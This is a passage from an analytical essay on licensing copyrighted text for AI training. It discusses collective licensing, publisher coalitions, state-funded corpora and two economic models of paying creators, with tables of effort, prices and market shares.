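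This works for retrieval because the system records which pages it fetched. A trained model keeps no such record, so it is hard to tell which of a million articles contributed to an answer. Sag argues that collective licensing as practised in music does not transfer to language model training, for technical and economic reasons. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, consider collective organisations uniquely equipped to help copyright owners earn money from AI. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which is itself such an organisation. In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson examines whether collective licensing of training data is feasible.

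The Yahoo deal therefore does little to widen anyone's training corpus. Training is becoming a less common part of AI licensing deals in general, according to Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

The fee could also become large. Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. At 15%, the small developer in the example would owe $3 million a year and the mid-sized one $75 million. A percentage fee scales with a company's revenue but not its profit, so it could still bankrupt a start-up that spends everything it earns on computing.

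### SPUR and the publishers' bargaining power

The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that it had gained more than 40 new members by October, including the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and the *Atlantic*. SPUR wants publishers to agree on common standards for AI licences, but each member can still refuse a deal or set its own price.

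Standard terms would save small developers some legal costs by leaving them fewer clauses to negotiate. But those savings could disappear if publishers also coordinated their prices. Such coordination might also break competition law, and collective bargaining by copyright owners in the United States probably needs a specific exemption.

Common standards also do little to help a small site that no developer has heard of. Jia and colleagues propose a data exchange that would test samples of each seller's text on small models and estimate how much the text helps with a given task. A specialist blog could then show a buyer that its text is useful. They describe the proposal as an outline with many unsolved problems, including how to test millions of datasets at a reasonable cost.

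### A duty to license on equal terms

ASCAP and BMI are large collective organisations that license songwriters' work to broadcasters and venues. US court orders have long required them to license any music user that applies. If the two sides can't agree on a fee, a judge sets it. The EU's order on Google's search data applies a similar idea to queries and clicks.

A duty to license web text on equal terms would prevent exclusive deals and refusals like Thomson Reuters's refusal to license its headnotes to Ross, but it would not make a flat annual fee more affordable. To help small developers, the rule would have to define "equal terms" as the same percentage of each developer's revenue, which would make it close to a compulsory licence.

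Creators might earn slightly less, because owners could no longer charge extra for exclusivity. Owners would also have to supply data to companies that intend to use it to replace them, and the court rejected that kind of use in Ross's case.

### Text paid for by the state

A government could instead buy rights to text and give it to everyone. The Norwegian experiment showed how hard this is, since the team could not release the protected works or some of the newspapers it had planned to publish.

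HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 a book works out to five cents a word for a book of 100,000 words. At that rate, the 27 billion words of protected books and newspapers in the Norwegian experiment would cost nearly $1.4 billion, or about $240 for every Norwegian. A state could surely negotiate a lower rate for old newspapers, but the calculation shows why public corpora rely so heavily on text that is already free to use.

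India is trying to make existing data easier to share. On 31 October 2026, its electronics ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). Such a framework may open up data that organisations have been afraid to share, but it does not provide money to buy newspaper archives.

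If a state paid creators for a corpus that anyone could download, OpenAI and Google could also use it for free, and taxpayers would be paying for text that those companies could easily afford. The state could limit access to small developers and researchers, but it would need contracts and audits to stop them from passing the text on.

### Does unpaid use shrink the supply of good text?

Publishers argue that AI developers are undermining their own supply of training data. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at the *New York Times*, says that AI products depend on high-quality journalism. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, add a fairness argument, asking whether people whose work trained a model will share in the value it creates. They warn that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once a model can cheaply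 imitate that style.

There is some evidence that AI reduces the number of people who visit and contribute to websites. Traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, declined significantly after ChatGPT was released, and a field experiment found that Google's AI Overviews divert readers from the publishers they summarise. These losses occur because people read AI answers instead of visiting the sites, so a ban on unpaid training would not bring the visitors back. Stack Overflow's contributors also never wrote for money. Payment should matter more to newsrooms, which have to pay salaries.

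*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models how payment affects creators' effort. In the model, one AI company buys content from many creators. Every user question has a best answer, and each creator's content is an imperfect estimate of it. Some of the error is specific to the creator, who can reduce it with effort. The rest comes from a shared trend or prejudice, which "original" creators hardly follow and "imitators" follow closely. The company combines all the content and earns more when the result is more precise.

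The company sets a price per unit of effort, and each creator then chooses how hard to work. Each unit of effort is harder than the last, so *h* units cost the creator *ch*²/2, where *c* is a constant.

The table covers an original creator with *c* set to 1. Each unit of effort adds one unit of value, so the best effort for society is 1, the point at which another unit would cost as much as it adds. The company would have to pay a price of 1 per unit to get that much effort, which would leave it with nothing. It earns most at a price of 0.5, which halves the creator's effort. The last row assumes a collective organisation with the same bargaining power as the company, no running costs and no better alternative for either side.

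| | Effort | Value to the company | Payment | Company's profit | Creator's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company sets the price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Collective organisation bargains | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the creator still receives 1 per unit, which encourages full effort, but pays the company a fixed 0.25 so that both profit. Economists call this a two-part tariff.

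When the company sets the price, imitators lose less of their effort than original creators do, because their work overlaps so much that society needs little from each of them. In a very large market of identical imitators, effort stays at 79% of the ideal, compared with 50% for an original creator. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The term refers to lost effort and doesn't imply that original creators earn less per unit.

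These results rest on different assumptions:

- Free use stops all work because the creators have no other income. A newspaper with subscribers would keep publishing, though perhaps with fewer reporters.
- The 50% figure requires a single buyer that dictates the price. If several developers each bought a copy, creators would probably earn more and work harder.
- The collective organisation achieves the ideal effort only if it knows how original each creator is and acts faithfully for all of them. Dai and colleagues present this as a benchmark, not a finished policy. ILC, for comparison, divides its money by use and credit.

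A second version of the model follows the market over time. As AI improves, imitators rely on it more and their work grows more alike. The company pays everyone the same price and considers only immediate profit. As imitators' text loses its value, the price falls below a ceiling of 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the number of imitators per original creator. With nine imitators per original creator, the ceiling is 0.1, a tenth of the most that a unit of original work can add. If original creators then leave, the AI's precision stops improving however much imitative text the company buys.

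This pessimistic result depends on the single price. Dai and colleagues note that original creators would not leave if the company could pay them separately. Developers already pay News Corp and Reddit different amounts, so the result fits bulk purchases of web text better than the best-known licence deals. Neither version of the model includes a second developer, so the paper can't show whether a collective licence would help small developers compete. It might not, because an organisation strong enough to bargain with Google could overcharge them.

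### How payment can cost creators their customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like a stock photo site, with two creators of unequal quality and an AI system trained on their work. Customers differ in taste. They can buy a creator's picture, which may not be quite what they want, or generate one that matches their taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI pictures. Creators bear a cost to stay on the platform, and if they leave, the platform loses their work as training data.

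If creators aren't paid when their work is used to train AI, they earn money only from their own sales. The platform needs their data, so it has to price their work low enough to attract customers and keep the weaker creator from leaving. If creators also receive a share of the AI revenue, the weaker creator's share covers her cost of staying even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can then raise the price of human work and steer customers to AI without losing the data.

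The table applies the paper's formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which the better creator has a quality of 0.7, the weaker one has a quality of 0.4, and creators receive 30% of revenue.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI content | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers of the better creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
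| Customers of the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers of the AI | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |

Before AI, the remaining 45% of customers bought nothing. The AI is just as good and costs the same with or without payment, so the change in sales comes entirely from how the platform prices human work. Both creators earn more with payment because their share of AI revenue exceeds what they lose in sales. Customers are worse off, and in this example the platform's profit falls by about 9%.

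Much depends on whether creators can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform that doesn't pay creators would have less reason to protect their sales if it kept permanent rights to their old work. Much of the web works this way, since old articles remain in Common Crawl after a newspaper blocks its crawler. An AI developer also doesn't set a newspaper's subscription price. The model therefore fits YouTube or a photo agency far better than a licence between OpenAI and News Corp.

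The result also requires AI that is easy to use. If customers struggle with prompts to get what they want, the weaker creator regains some sales. How creators divide the money can also matter. A creator whose work barely improves the AI can afford to stay if everyone gets an equal share, but may earn too little if payment depends on contribution.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because each leaves out what the other studies. Luo and colleagues assume that the quality of creators' work is fixed, so payment can't improve it. In Dai's model, payment is the only reason to make an effort, and nobody sells to the public. A policy meant to keep journalists employed should be judged both on whether royalties fund new reporting and on whether newspapers keep readers of their own.

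### Where access and payment can be reconciled

Small developers would pay so little in royalties that exempting them would cost creators almost nothing. A 5% royalty on the three developers in the earlier example would raise $1,026 million a year. If the first $20 million of each developer's revenue were exempt, the small developer would pay nothing and creators would still receive $1,023 million. Universities could have the same exemption. Creators would lose more in a market with many small companies, but the exemption would also be less necessary there.

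Divided equally among 3,000 publishers, $1 billion would give each about $340,000, only enough to employ a few reporters. A higher rate would support more journalism, but it would also raise prices for AI users if the study for the European Parliament is right.

Revenue sharing is harder to apply to open-weight models, because their developers may have no revenue to share. A law could instead charge companies that build profitable products on those models, but enforcing it would require tracing which models each product uses. Exempting open-weight models entirely would encourage large companies to train on protected text, release the model for free and earn money from services built on it.

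No fee can give every developer access and also preserve an owner's right to refuse. A compulsory licence would open a newspaper's articles to every developer, including those its editors distrust, and would override the conditions Te Hiku Media places on its recordings of Māori speech. Voluntary licensing lets owners keep that control, but a developer like Ross then cannot buy text from a rival that refuses to sell.
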